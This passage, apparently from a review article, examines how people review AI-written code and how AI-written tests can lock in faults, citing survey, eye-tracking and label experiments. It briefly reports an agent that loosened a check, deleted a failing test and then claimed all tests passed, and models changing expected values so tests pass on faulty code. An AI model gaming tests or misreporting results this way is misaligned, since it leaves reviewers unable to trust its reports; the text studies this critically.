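Researchers could test for the effect by placing `average_rating` near the end of two long series of changes, one in which half the earlier changes contain faults and another in which only one in twenty does. Reviewers would learn after each change whether they had missed anything. If those reviewing the second series missed the problem with unrated products more often, the researchers could use timing and eye tracking to check whether they had stopped sooner or had never opened the file that calls the function.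 To find out whether reviewers had interpreted the code more charitably, the researchers could ask those who approved the change whether they had thought of an empty list and, if so, why they had let it pass.

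## People judging code written by AI, 2021 to 2026

In the code-label experiments above, the "machine" was a repair tool that fixes one bug at a time. In 2021 GitHub released Copilot, a coding assistant built on a large language model, and such models now write far more than bug fixes. Some work as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human help. A change usually arrives as a pull request, which contains the new code, a description and often some tests. Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI coding tools, report that AI generates about 30% of their new code (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*).

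Some writers fear that fluent AI code makes reviewers accept it too easily, but many reviewers say they distrust AI code and check it more carefully. It is also possible that reviewers treat the same code in much the same way whether they think a person or an AI wrote it.

### Code that looks right

The software engineer Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that AI removes a safeguard. Programmers changing unfamiliar code by hand will probably fail unless they first understand it. An AI can produce a change that passes the project's automatic tests before anyone has understood it. A reviewer may then approve the change, wrongly believing they understand it, and nothing in the process will correct them.

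Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they do. He suspects the same applies to algorithms and program designs.

Finally, he argues that a language model's code tends to look right even when it is wrong, because the model builds its output from probable continuations of the text so far. Human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of memory or a misread specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently may notice them.

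Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, could make matters worse. It leads to errors of commission, in which people accept a wrong suggestion, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine failed to handle. If an AI had written `average_rating` with a neat comment and sensible names, a reviewer who trusted the AI and never thought of products without ratings would make an error of omission.

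Automation bias overlaps with confirmation bias but is distinct from it. A reviewer who approves a change unread because an AI wrote it shows only automation bias, since they have not interpreted any evidence. If they read the change but interpret a doubtful line charitably because they expect the AI to be right, they show both biases.

Spinellis presents no measurements, and part of the argument applies to all code review. Reviewers have always been able to approve a colleague's change without understanding it, but the colleague usually had to understand it. When an agent writes the change, the reviewer may be the first person with a chance to understand it. Whether faults in AI code are harder to see is a separate question, and to answer it researchers would have to compare how often reviewers catch similar faults in code written by people and by AI.

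An experiment by Perry and colleagues gives some indirect support. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), people who had an AI assistant for security-related programming wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. However, the 47 participants were writing code, not reviewing someone else's.

### What reviewers say they do

Rahman and colleagues also surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. 65% rated their initial trust in the AI's code lower, 24% rated the two equally and 11% rated the AI's code higher. When asked directly, 61% said they require more evidence before approving the AI's code.

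| Answer | Code by a person | Code by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves the change and records the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Runs or inspects tests to check complicated logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
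| Simulates complicated logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Reasoning through the critical cases is close to a falsifying check, so if reviewers do this more often for AI code, distrust may be making them better testers. But the same people were less likely to say they mentally simulate an AI's logic, and they chose about as many checking methods for AI code (2.9 on average) as for human code (3.0).

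Many respondents also recognised the danger that Spinellis describes. Of the 225 people who answered an open question about approving AI changes, 158 described it as harder than approving human ones. Forty-six of them mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 64 mentioned the AI's lack of context about the wider project. Knowing that faulty code can look right should make reviewers more careful, but it doesn't guarantee that they will spot the faults.

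The survey recorded what people say they do, which may differ from what they do when they are busy. The researchers had found email addresses for nearly 3,900 developers and also advertised on LinkedIn, so the people who replied may have had stronger opinions than those who did not. Asking about human and AI code side by side may also have encouraged respondents to report a difference, although they could say there was none. Another questionnaire, described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), was more likely to encourage this because some of its questions mentioned low-effort AI contributions and stricter review criteria.

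### What pull-request records show

Records of actual reviews don't depend on self-reports. Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code from 300 open-source projects. Human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when an AI agent had written the code than when a person had.

The conversations could be longer because people checked more closely, but also because the code was worse or because agents misunderstood comments that then had to be repeated. Zhong and colleagues found some evidence of misunderstanding. When an AI made the last comment in a conversation, projects rejected between 7.1% and 25.8% of pull requests, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with 0.9% to 7.8% when a person did. The researchers took this as a sign that agents struggle to act on feedback.

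The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing an agent's code, compared with 116,874 about code by people. The researchers identified authors by the account that submitted the pull request, so people may have generated some of the "human-written" code with AI. Most importantly, a reviewer who approves a change without commenting on any line leaves no conversation to count.

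*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares pull requests with and without traces of AI use. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces. The rate was typically lower for the ones with traces, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few people who submit many changes account for much of it. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", whom the researchers defined by how much they submit, not by evidence of AI use. In a fixed group of active projects, their rate fell less, from about 50% in early 2024 to 40%. Reviewers may therefore be skipping changes because there are so many, not because an AI wrote them.

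*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests made by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. Projects also approved AI-assisted changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from people who owned little of the code than when they came from core members. For changes made without AI, people who owned little of the code waited longer than core members. A project might have good reasons for this, such as giving newcomers simple tasks to do with AI, but one would not expect it if maintainers generally distrusted AI code.

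Low review rates and long conversations can occur together. For example, a maintainer might merge nine agent-written changes without review and argue at length about the tenth. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at one company. AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging, even as the share of all pull requests with any human review fell.

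None of these records can show how much a reviewer was reacting to AI authorship and how much to the code itself. AI-written changes may differ from human ones in size, purpose and quality, and any of these could affect how people review them.

### Changing only the label

An experiment can separate the two by showing people the same code with different labels for its provenance (who or what wrote it). Singh and colleagues (2026) did this with 385 participants in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit offered in response to a reviewer's comment, which people can accept with one click on sites such as GitHub.

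The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Different participants saw different combinations. The analysis also took account of whether the revision was correct, which gave four possible outcomes:

| | Participant accepts | Participant rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct revision | appropriate compliance | under-compliance |
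| Incorrect revision | over-compliance | appropriate compliance |

`average_rating` can illustrate over-compliance, although it was not part of the experiment. Suppose a reviewer comments that the function fails for products without ratings, and someone proposes dividing by `max(len(ratings), 1)` instead. The error disappears, but every unrated product now shows an average of 0.0, which looks like a very low rating. A person who checks only that the revision addresses the comment will probably accept it.

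Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions or on the effect of complexity. Singh and colleagues treated any observed differences between the labels as preliminary.

The researchers had predicted the effect of complexity because they reasoned that complex code increases mental load and uncertainty, so reviewers rely more on quick judgements and on the suggestion they are shown. The result fits this explanation, but the decisions alone do not show how people reached them. Some participants may have given up early, and others may have searched carefully without finding the fault.

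The result for the label does not rule out a modest effect. If half of reviewers would accept a certain incorrect revision, then with 385 people divided equally between two labels, the difference in acceptance would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if all of them judged an incorrect revision. An effect of five points could easily go undetected, and it would matter in a company that accepts thousands of revisions a year.

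The label had surprisingly little influence on decisions, given that 65% of practitioners say they trust AI code less. People may not act on the distrust they report. Or they may distrust whole pull requests, where they miss having an author who can explain the design, but not small edits they can read for themselves.

### Longer looks at labelled code

Labelling code as written by AI can change how people read it without changing what they decide. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some sections as the work of "CodeForgeAI", an invented tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a section with a label and others saw the same section without one.

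Participants spent more time with their eyes fixed on a section when it had the label, up to 60% more for complex code. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of the jumps between fixations, since people who read closely tend to make shorter jumps, and found no change. Twenty participants said they judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria, while 12 said they applied different ones, such as putting more emphasis on whether the logic was correct.

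Suspicion of AI is only one explanation for the longer looks at labelled sections. The highlighting on those sections could also have drawn people's eyes. Each label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it. Some treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, which takes time but is a confirming check. The unlabelled sections had neither a prompt nor a highlight, so the experiment did not compare an AI label with an equivalent human one.

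Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of them participants found, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. An earlier study that they cite found that people who spent longer looking at faulty code found more bugs. The extra attention therefore plausibly helped, but Khojah and colleagues' experiment does not show that it did.

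In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students validated and repaired code from a language model. According to Rahman and colleagues, disclosing the code's origin increased some forms of checking and improved some aspects of performance. Repairing code forces people to work through it, whereas participants in Singh's experiment only had to accept or reject it. That may be why disclosure made a difference in Tang's study but had no detectable effect in Singh's.

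### Why the style of AI code could still matter

A label experiment gives both groups the same code with different labels, so it cannot show whether the way an AI writes code changes how people review it.

The following percentages are invented. They show how often reviewers might miss the same fault, depending on how the code looks and what the label says:

| | Labelled as written by a person | Labelled as written by AI |
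|---|---|---|
| Typical human style | 30% missed | 30% missed |
| Typical AI style | 50% missed | 50% missed |

The label makes no difference here, but the style adds 20 percentage points to the share of missed faults. An experiment that used code in only one style would correctly find no effect of the label, but it could not detect the effect of the style. If Spinellis is right that plausible code makes reviewers less vigilant, it should do so under either label, because the code is the same.

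To test his argument, researchers could leave the check for an empty list out of two versions of `average_rating`, one in a typical human style and one in a typical AI style, and assign the labels at random. They would need to decide whether to make the two versions equally complex. Keeping them equal would isolate the polish of AI code but could remove one of the ways it differs from human code.

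There are signs that AI-written changes are more complex than human-written ones. Forty-three of the 158 survey respondents who found AI changes harder to approve mentioned needless complexity, duplication or difficult maintenance. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted code suggestions from AI reviewers increased complexity and length more than those from human reviewers. If AI-written changes are generally more complex too, the effect that Singh and colleagues found would lead reviewers to accept more faulty ones, even if they paid no attention to who wrote them. This is an inference from separate studies, and nobody has yet tested it directly.

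### Developers observed using language models

Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched seven student and seven professional developers decide what to do with AI code as a language model produced it. Each developer spent an hour on their own work, thinking aloud and using whichever model they liked. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions and coded each one for signs of 90 biases, grouped into 15 categories.

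| Actions | Coded as biased | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a language model | 456 | 808 | 56.4% |
| Not involving one | 527 | 1,205 | 43.7% |
| All | 983 | 2,013 | 48.8% |

(The article's abstract wrongly says that interactions with language models account for 56.4% of the biased actions. They account for 456 of 983, or 46.4%.)

These figures do not show that language models cause bias, because the developers chose when to use one and may have done so mainly when the work was hard or unfamiliar. The study also shares two weaknesses with the 2020 field study by Chattopadhyay and colleagues. The researchers settled the coding of the data by discussion, and one developer's habits could be counted many times in the totals.

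The categories were also very broad. Saying "thank you" to a chatbot could count as bias, under the heading "humanization". Only 77 of the 808 actions involving a language model came under "belief confirmation", the category that includes confirmation bias. Another 102 came under "suggester preference", which includes automation bias. The most common category was "instant gratification", with 156 actions. One example is accepting code because it runs, without considering later problems.

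One developer did not want to deal with HTML, the language of web pages, so he asked ChatGPT for a complete solution and pasted it in without reviewing it. When it failed, he switched to another AI tool and did the same until, after seven minutes, he had a version that ran without errors. He tested each version only by checking whether it ran.

While looking for a bug, another developer received a faulty answer from ChatGPT. When it later gave him the correct answer, he dismissed it, assuming it was also wrong. His mistake shows that distrust of AI can lead to confirmation bias too, because people who expect its answers to be wrong may fail to recognise a correct one.

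The coded biases also had little connection with whether developers later reversed an action. Developers reversed 29.8% of the biased actions that involved a language model, and the published totals imply a rate of about 29.0% for the unbiased ones. In the 2020 study, the corresponding figures for all actions were 80% and 31%. The biases Zhou and colleagues identified may have done harm that did not appear within the hour, but their data provide little evidence of how much.

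### Checking an AI's answers outside programming

Two experiments on other kinds of work show more clearly how people come to accept a machine's mistakes. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked whether an AI had extracted the right figures from tables in companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. They could accept each figure or flag it as wrong.

Some participants also had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error. They made fewer corrections than the others and accepted more wrong figures. The researchers chose who had to do this, so the result is good evidence that people let more errors through when correcting them takes more work. Code review often has the same imbalance, since approving a change takes one click, while objecting to it means explaining the problem and perhaps arguing about it.

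A week before the task, some participants answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. These attitudes predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while people who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. But the researchers did not assign these attitudes, so sceptics may have done better because they were more careful in general.

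The finding suggests another reason why a label might have no average effect. As with hidden names, opposite reactions could cancel out, if sceptics check AI code more carefully and enthusiasts check it less carefully. An experiment on labels could look for this by asking participants about their attitudes beforehand.

Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, and neither did making the AI's first three tables all right or all wrong. Three tables may be too few to change someone's opinion of a tool, so this does not show that people would stay alert after months of good results.

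In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an AI's answers when they have plenty of time. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants rated their confidence in each answer, saw the answer from a version of GPT-4, and rated their confidence again. They rated it a third time after about 20 minutes of online research. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

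On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart. But in the end they were right on about 74% of the questions, no better than if they had accepted every answer from the AI. Half the participants also received research questions that the AI had written to help them check its answer, but these did not improve their overall accuracy.

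Participants often explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing is a good reason for confidence only if the search would probably have found a contradiction had there been one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant starts out 75% confident in the AI's answer, and that research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If the research turns up nothing, their confidence should rise to 81%.

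So people can reason well and still become more confident in a particular wrong answer, but their average confidence in wrong answers should not rise. In the invented case, confidence starts at 75%. Out of 100 wrong answers, it would rise to 81% for 70 and fall to zero for 30, for an average of 57%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with the AI, or to the failure to find evidence against it.

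Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Deference may also have played a part, since one participant wrote that they had not understood the subject well enough to decide and had leaned towards the AI because it was usually right. The AI got only 12 of the questions wrong, and the participants were not experts in the subjects. A professional reviewer should do better with familiar code. But a reviewer makes a similar mistake by running `average_rating` on five lists of ratings, none of them empty, and growing more confident with each correct average.

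### More changes, fewer faults in each

Even if AI code contains fewer faults than human code, more faults could get past reviewers, because there is more code to review. In this calculation all the rates are invented:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 300 |
| Share of changes with a fault | 20% | 5% |
| Faulty changes | 20 | 15 |
| Share of faulty changes that reviewers catch | 60% | 40% |
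| Faulty changes caught | 12 | 6 |
| Faulty changes that escape | 8 | 9 |

Each change is a quarter as likely to be faulty, yet nine faulty changes escape instead of eight because reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If reviewers still caught 60%, only six would escape. To keep the number at eight, they would have to catch seven of the 15 faulty changes, or about 47%.

Reviewers might catch a smaller share of faults for reasons unrelated to AI labels. If the team has the same number of hours for review, each change gets a third of the time. Faults are also rarer, so the prevalence effect could make reviewers more likely to miss them.

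The share of changes that let a fault through falls from 8% to 3%, but the number of faults rises from eight to nine. The team may still be better off if the 300 changes provide three times as much useful software. If many of the changes are unnecessary, the team has accepted an extra fault for little benefit.

He et al. report that at a company with a "2x mandate", the number of pull requests per developer rose to about 1.8 times its earlier level. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If these changes cover the same period, then for every 100 pull requests before, there were about 180 after. The number reviewed by a person rose from 89 to about 122, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 58.

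The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before. Pull requests that undid earlier changes rose to about 1.4 times their previous number per developer, a smaller increase than for pull requests overall. This resembles the invented example, with fewer failures per change but more in total. However, He and colleagues point out that such counts leave out many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. People may also take longer to notice problems in code that nobody read.

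Using AI to review the code may not relieve the pressure either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, reports that many participants had turned to AI review because they could not keep up with the volume. The researchers compared how much people used or encountered AI review with how much difficulty they had, and the results did not support the idea that AI review removes the problem. The comparison cannot show whether AI review helped, because the people with the most to review may also have been the most likely to adopt it.

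## When the author of the code also supplies the passing tests

A reviewer with too many changes to read may turn to the tests instead, but the agent that wrote the code often wrote those tests too. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents and found test changes in about half of those that changed code.

A passing test is reassuring because the code's output matches someone's separate idea of what the code should do. If the expected result comes from the code itself, the test will pass whether or not the code is right.

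### A discount that loses a cent

Suppose a shop's specification says, "Take 15% off the price and round to the nearest cent, with half a cent rounded up." An agent submits this function, which works in whole cents:

```
def discounted(cents):
    return cents * 85 // 100
```

In Python, `//` divides and drops the fraction, so the function always rounds down. The exact discounted price of a $19.95 item is $16.9575. The specification requires $16.96, but the function returns 1695, or $16.95. The agent also submits a test, which passes:

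```
assert discounted(1995) == 1695
```

The agent may have run the function and copied its output, or followed the code line by line to get the same number. A tester who worked from the specification would multiply 19.95 by 0.85, round the result to 16.96, and write:

```
assert discounted(1995) == 1696
```

This test fails and exposes the fault. Both tests use the same input, and both are positive tests, because the specification states the rule. The problem is therefore the test oracle, not positive test bias. In Klayman and Ha's terms, the agent has tested the hypothesis that the function returns whatever it returns. H and T coincide by construction, so no number of tests written this way could refute it.

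The tester who has the specification still has to choose inputs well. Half of all possible prices expose the fault, but prices in whole dollars and prices ending in 99 cents never do. Someone who tried $10, $20 and $19.99 would see three correct results.

An agent can also write a worthless passing test without copying anything. If it misreads the specification as "round down", it may write both the function and the test from that misreading. The two will agree, but their agreement is not evidence that the reading was right.

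### Counting the tests that protect a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often a language model writes tests like the agent's. They inserted small artificial faults into 145 accepted pull requests from three open-source Python libraries, and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model-written test could detect.

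They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the faulty code and the version from before the pull request, and asked it to write a test of the changed lines. The model had up to six attempts to make its test pass. They then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

| Category | Faulty code | Correct code | Discount test of this kind | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
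| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | `discounted(1995) == 1696` | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | `discounted(1995) == 1695` | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | `discounted(2000) == 1700` | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | `discounted(1995) == 1700` | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. Ordinary test generators would do worse, because they keep only tests that pass on the code they receive and so discard every test that reveals the fault. According to the published counts, between 11% and 29% of the remaining tests would enforce the fault.

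Charoosaei and colleagues name two causes, which their experiment does not separate. A model that has only the faulty code may assume that the code's behaviour is intended. Because every test must pass, any test that contradicts the code is then removed or rewritten. An agent might first write 1696 as the expected value, see the test fail, and change the number to 1695. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that replaced a check for the exact value 5 with one that almost any value would satisfy. The agent also deleted a failing test from another suite and then reported that 100% of the tests passed.

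Fault-enforcing tests also make faults harder to correct. When a developer fixes the rounding in `discounted`, the agent's test fails, and they have to work out whether the new code or the old test is wrong. Charoosaei and colleagues followed such tests through later pull requests, and between 83% and 91% still enforced their fault at the end. The projects' own tests eventually exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

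The faults in this experiment were artificial, and the model had no separate statement of what the code should do. Developers who use an agent normally tell it what they want, which might help it notice when the code is wrong.

### Adding the specification

Studies from 2024 had already shown that faulty code misleads models. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models whether given assertions were correct. With the fullest prompt, GPT-4o-mini recognised 60% of correct assertions when the code was correct, but only 47% when the code was faulty. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) found that model-written tests detected 13.5% of bugs when the prompt contained correct code and 7.1% when it contained incorrect code.

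Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, revisited the question with newer models and varied whether the models saw the code. They collected faulty programs that models had written for standard programming exercises, excluded those that failed more than half of the reference tests and, for each exercise, kept the fault that was hardest to detect. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests.

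Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the model wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty code. Models that received both the description and the code in a new conversation also did worse than those with only the description, by 13.2 percentage points on average. Providing the description along with the code improved detection by 1.9 points over providing the code alone, and the improvement was not statistically significant for any model.

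Neither the number of tests nor the share of the code they ran explains the gap. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, although they were often the least likely to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs differed. This suggests that the other tests often reached the fault but expected the wrong result, as the agent's discount test does. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the assertions directly, but they allowed models to repair only tests that would not compile, so a rule that tests must pass cannot explain the result. Asking models to reason step by step or to verify their own tests did not close the gap.

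Even when the models could not see the code, they missed three quarters of the faults, which the researchers had selected for being hard to detect. Every program in the experiment was faulty, so the results do not show that hiding the code is always better. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-written tests detected 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for human-written tests. That study concerned testing at the time of a fix, when someone already knows what was wrong.

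The main finding has therefore changed little since 2024, although researchers now study whole workflows and project histories as well as single assertions. Most of the models in the 2026 experiments on faulty code were small, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) also tested larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an error in the opposite direction. The researchers changed the behaviour of familiar programs and asked eight models to write tests for the changed versions without a specification. Of 119,163 tests, 23,977 failed on the changed program, and over 99% of those passed on the original. For example, one program counted distinct strings, and the researchers altered it to ignore the last string. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten strings that expected 10,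 although the altered program printed 9.

Haroon and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow the code, since the altered behaviour was meant to be the new requirement. If the alteration had been a mistake, the same test would have caught it. Models evidently don't always base their expected results on the code they are testing. They can also draw on similar programs from their training, which may help with a common exercise but is less likely to supply a rounding rule specific to one shop.

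### Tests that agents write while fixing issues

Agents can also run their tests and change the code in response, so their tests might be useful even if many of the expected results are wrong. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Separate tests decide whether an agent has solved each problem.

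GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models:

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write new tests | 371 | 366 |
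| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, but the results are compatible with Kimi K2 Thinking losing up to 6.4 percentage points. Agents told not to write tests could also still run the project's existing ones. The experiment therefore gives no sign that new test files helped much, but it does not show that testing is useless to agents.

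Much of what the agents wrote in these files did not check anything automatically. In the files Chen and colleagues analysed, all five models wrote more print statements than assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print statements and five assertions on the problems it solved. A script that prints 1695 finishes without an error, and the agent has to decide whether 1695 is right without having the written expected result that Myers and colleagues recommend.

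Two other studies compared agents' own test results with hidden tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and their own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests passed at about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of those that failed them. When the previous stage had failed the hidden tests, only 24.5% of the stages where the agent's tests passed also passed the hidden tests.

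*Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first passing test run in each of 893 attempts by the model Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent had run only its own script, 60% of its fixes passed the hidden tests, compared with 72% when it had run the project module or file that holds those tests. Running that module or file was a better guide, but 28% of the fixes that passed this run still failed the hidden tests. The 60% figure is less certain because only 5% of the attempts relied solely on the agent's own script.

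No study appears to have counted positive and negative tests in suites written by agents. The closest figure from Chen and colleagues is that 3.5% to 9.2% of assertions checked for a range, an approximate value or an expected error. This is a poor substitute because a negative test can also check for an exact value, such as −1 for an invalid input. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares how well tests written by agents and by people cover edge cases, which is closer but still not a count of positive and negative tests.

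*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and Yang, 2026) reports on 14,320 tests from four language models working without an agent's tools. Coverage was above 93% for true-or-false values, but 38.8% for empty arguments, 34.8% for missing (null) ones and 23.8% for negative numbers. The paper describes this as the same preference for normal inputs that people show.

Anyone who counts negative tests must also compare them with the specification. In the experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues, between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error. In a SciPy function, the researchers reversed a check for a missing setting, which made an ordinary call fail, and the model wrote a test requiring that failure. Someone who only counted tests that expect errors would have taken this one as a sign of thoroughness.

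### Is this confirmation bias?

Confirmation bias, in Nickerson's sense, depends on a prior belief or expectation. A language model produces each piece of text from the text before it. If that text includes a function that rounds down, the model becomes more likely to write 1695, whether or not it has anything like a belief that the function is correct. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) proposes measuring this influence directly by comparing the probability a model gives the same test when shown the buggy code and when shown the fixed code.

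The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues offers some evidence about the cause. If the cause were bias toward their own work, models should do worst when the faulty code appears earlier in the conversation as their own answer. Detection in that condition was 12.7 points lower on average than with the description alone, according to the published differences for the five models. (The article gives the average as 11.7.) It was 13.2 points lower than with the description alone when the researchers supplied the code and the description in a new conversation. Detection therefore fell when the code was present, apparently regardless of whether it appeared as the model's own earlier answer, although the researchers did not design these two comparisons to test this.

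"Tests conditioned on the code" is therefore a better description than "confirmation bias". It also covers EvoSuite, an older test generator that records what a program does without using a language model. And it suggests keeping the code out of the prompt, since telling a model to be more sceptical may do little while the code is still there. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that 75% of 20 model-based methods for generating oracles put the program under test in the prompt.

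The term "confirmation bias" fits better when the code stays the same and only a claim about it changes. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models found fewer vulnerabilities when a change was presented as free of bugs.

### What a reviewer can infer from a passing suite

The answer depends on where the expected results came from:

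| Source of the expected results | What a pass supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The code's output | the code runs and behaves as it did when the agent wrote the test | whether that behaviour is right |
| The specification, with the code in view | the code may match the specification on these inputs | whether the author followed the code where the two differ |
| The specification alone | the code matches one reading of the specification on these inputs | other inputs, and a misreading shared with the code's author |
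| Tests from before the change | the change has not broken what those tests check | whether the new behaviour is right |

The detection rates from Konstantinou and colleagues give a rough idea of how much passing each kind of test should raise confidence that a change is correct. If half of all changes are faulty and the tests never reject a correct one, passing tests whose expected results all come from the code's output leaves the chance that the change is correct at 50%. Passing tests that detect 14% of faults raises it to 54%, and passing tests that detect 25% raises it to 57%. Writing tests from the specification helps, but when faults are this hard to detect, a reviewer should still be far from certain that a change that passes is correct.

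Tests written from a specification can also be wrong. In *REAgent* (2026), a model writing tests for reported problems without extra guidance got only 13% right. A method that first worked out the requirements raised this to between 23% and 46%. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that a written specification improved fault detection, but that people still had to check the expected results. When such a test fails, the cause may therefore be a faulty test or an unclear specification.

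*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) concludes that judging a fix requires tracing where its tests came from and what they check. The finished suite often doesn't show this. If the discount test first expected 1696 and failed, the agent could have corrected the function or changed the expected number, and the suite would pass either way. The record of the agent's edits may show which it did.

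A reviewer without that record can still choose an expected result and work it out again. Charoosaei and colleagues advise comparing expected values with the specification or the pull request description rather than with the code's output. The specification is safer, because an agent may have written the description after the code. If the description reads "discounts round down to the cent", it matches the code and the test, and only the shop's original rule shows that a customer should pay $16.96.

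## Methods that make people and tools look for failure

A reviewer who recalculates a price from the shop's own rule can catch the fault in `discounted`, but only if they think to do it. Some methods are meant to make that more likely by changing the person's task, through separate testers, new instructions or training. Others use a tool to generate an input that exposes the fault.

### Separate testers

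The oldest advice is that programmers should not test their own programs. Myers and colleagues argue that people find it hard to look for faults in something they have just built, and that a programmer who has misread the specification will probably misread it again when writing the tests.

A separate tester can help with both problems, but may still work through the specification one sentence at a time. Leventhal's group studied testers who were given programs by the researchers, and they still ran about four positive tests for every negative one.

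Working as a tester may not reduce confirmation bias either. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese, 2025) reports that Calikli's group found active software testers more prone to confirmation bias than former testers or trained students. Calikli's group attributed this to habits formed by routine work and suggested giving testers other tasks from time to time. However, the group measured bias with reasoning puzzles, so the result does not show that active testers miss more faults.

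The bowling experiment gives some support for having someone else write the tests, since programs that presumably passed their authors' own tests often failed tests written by classmates. But some of those failures were probably disagreements about unstated behaviour, so this is weak evidence for such a common practice.

### Asking for evidence on both sides

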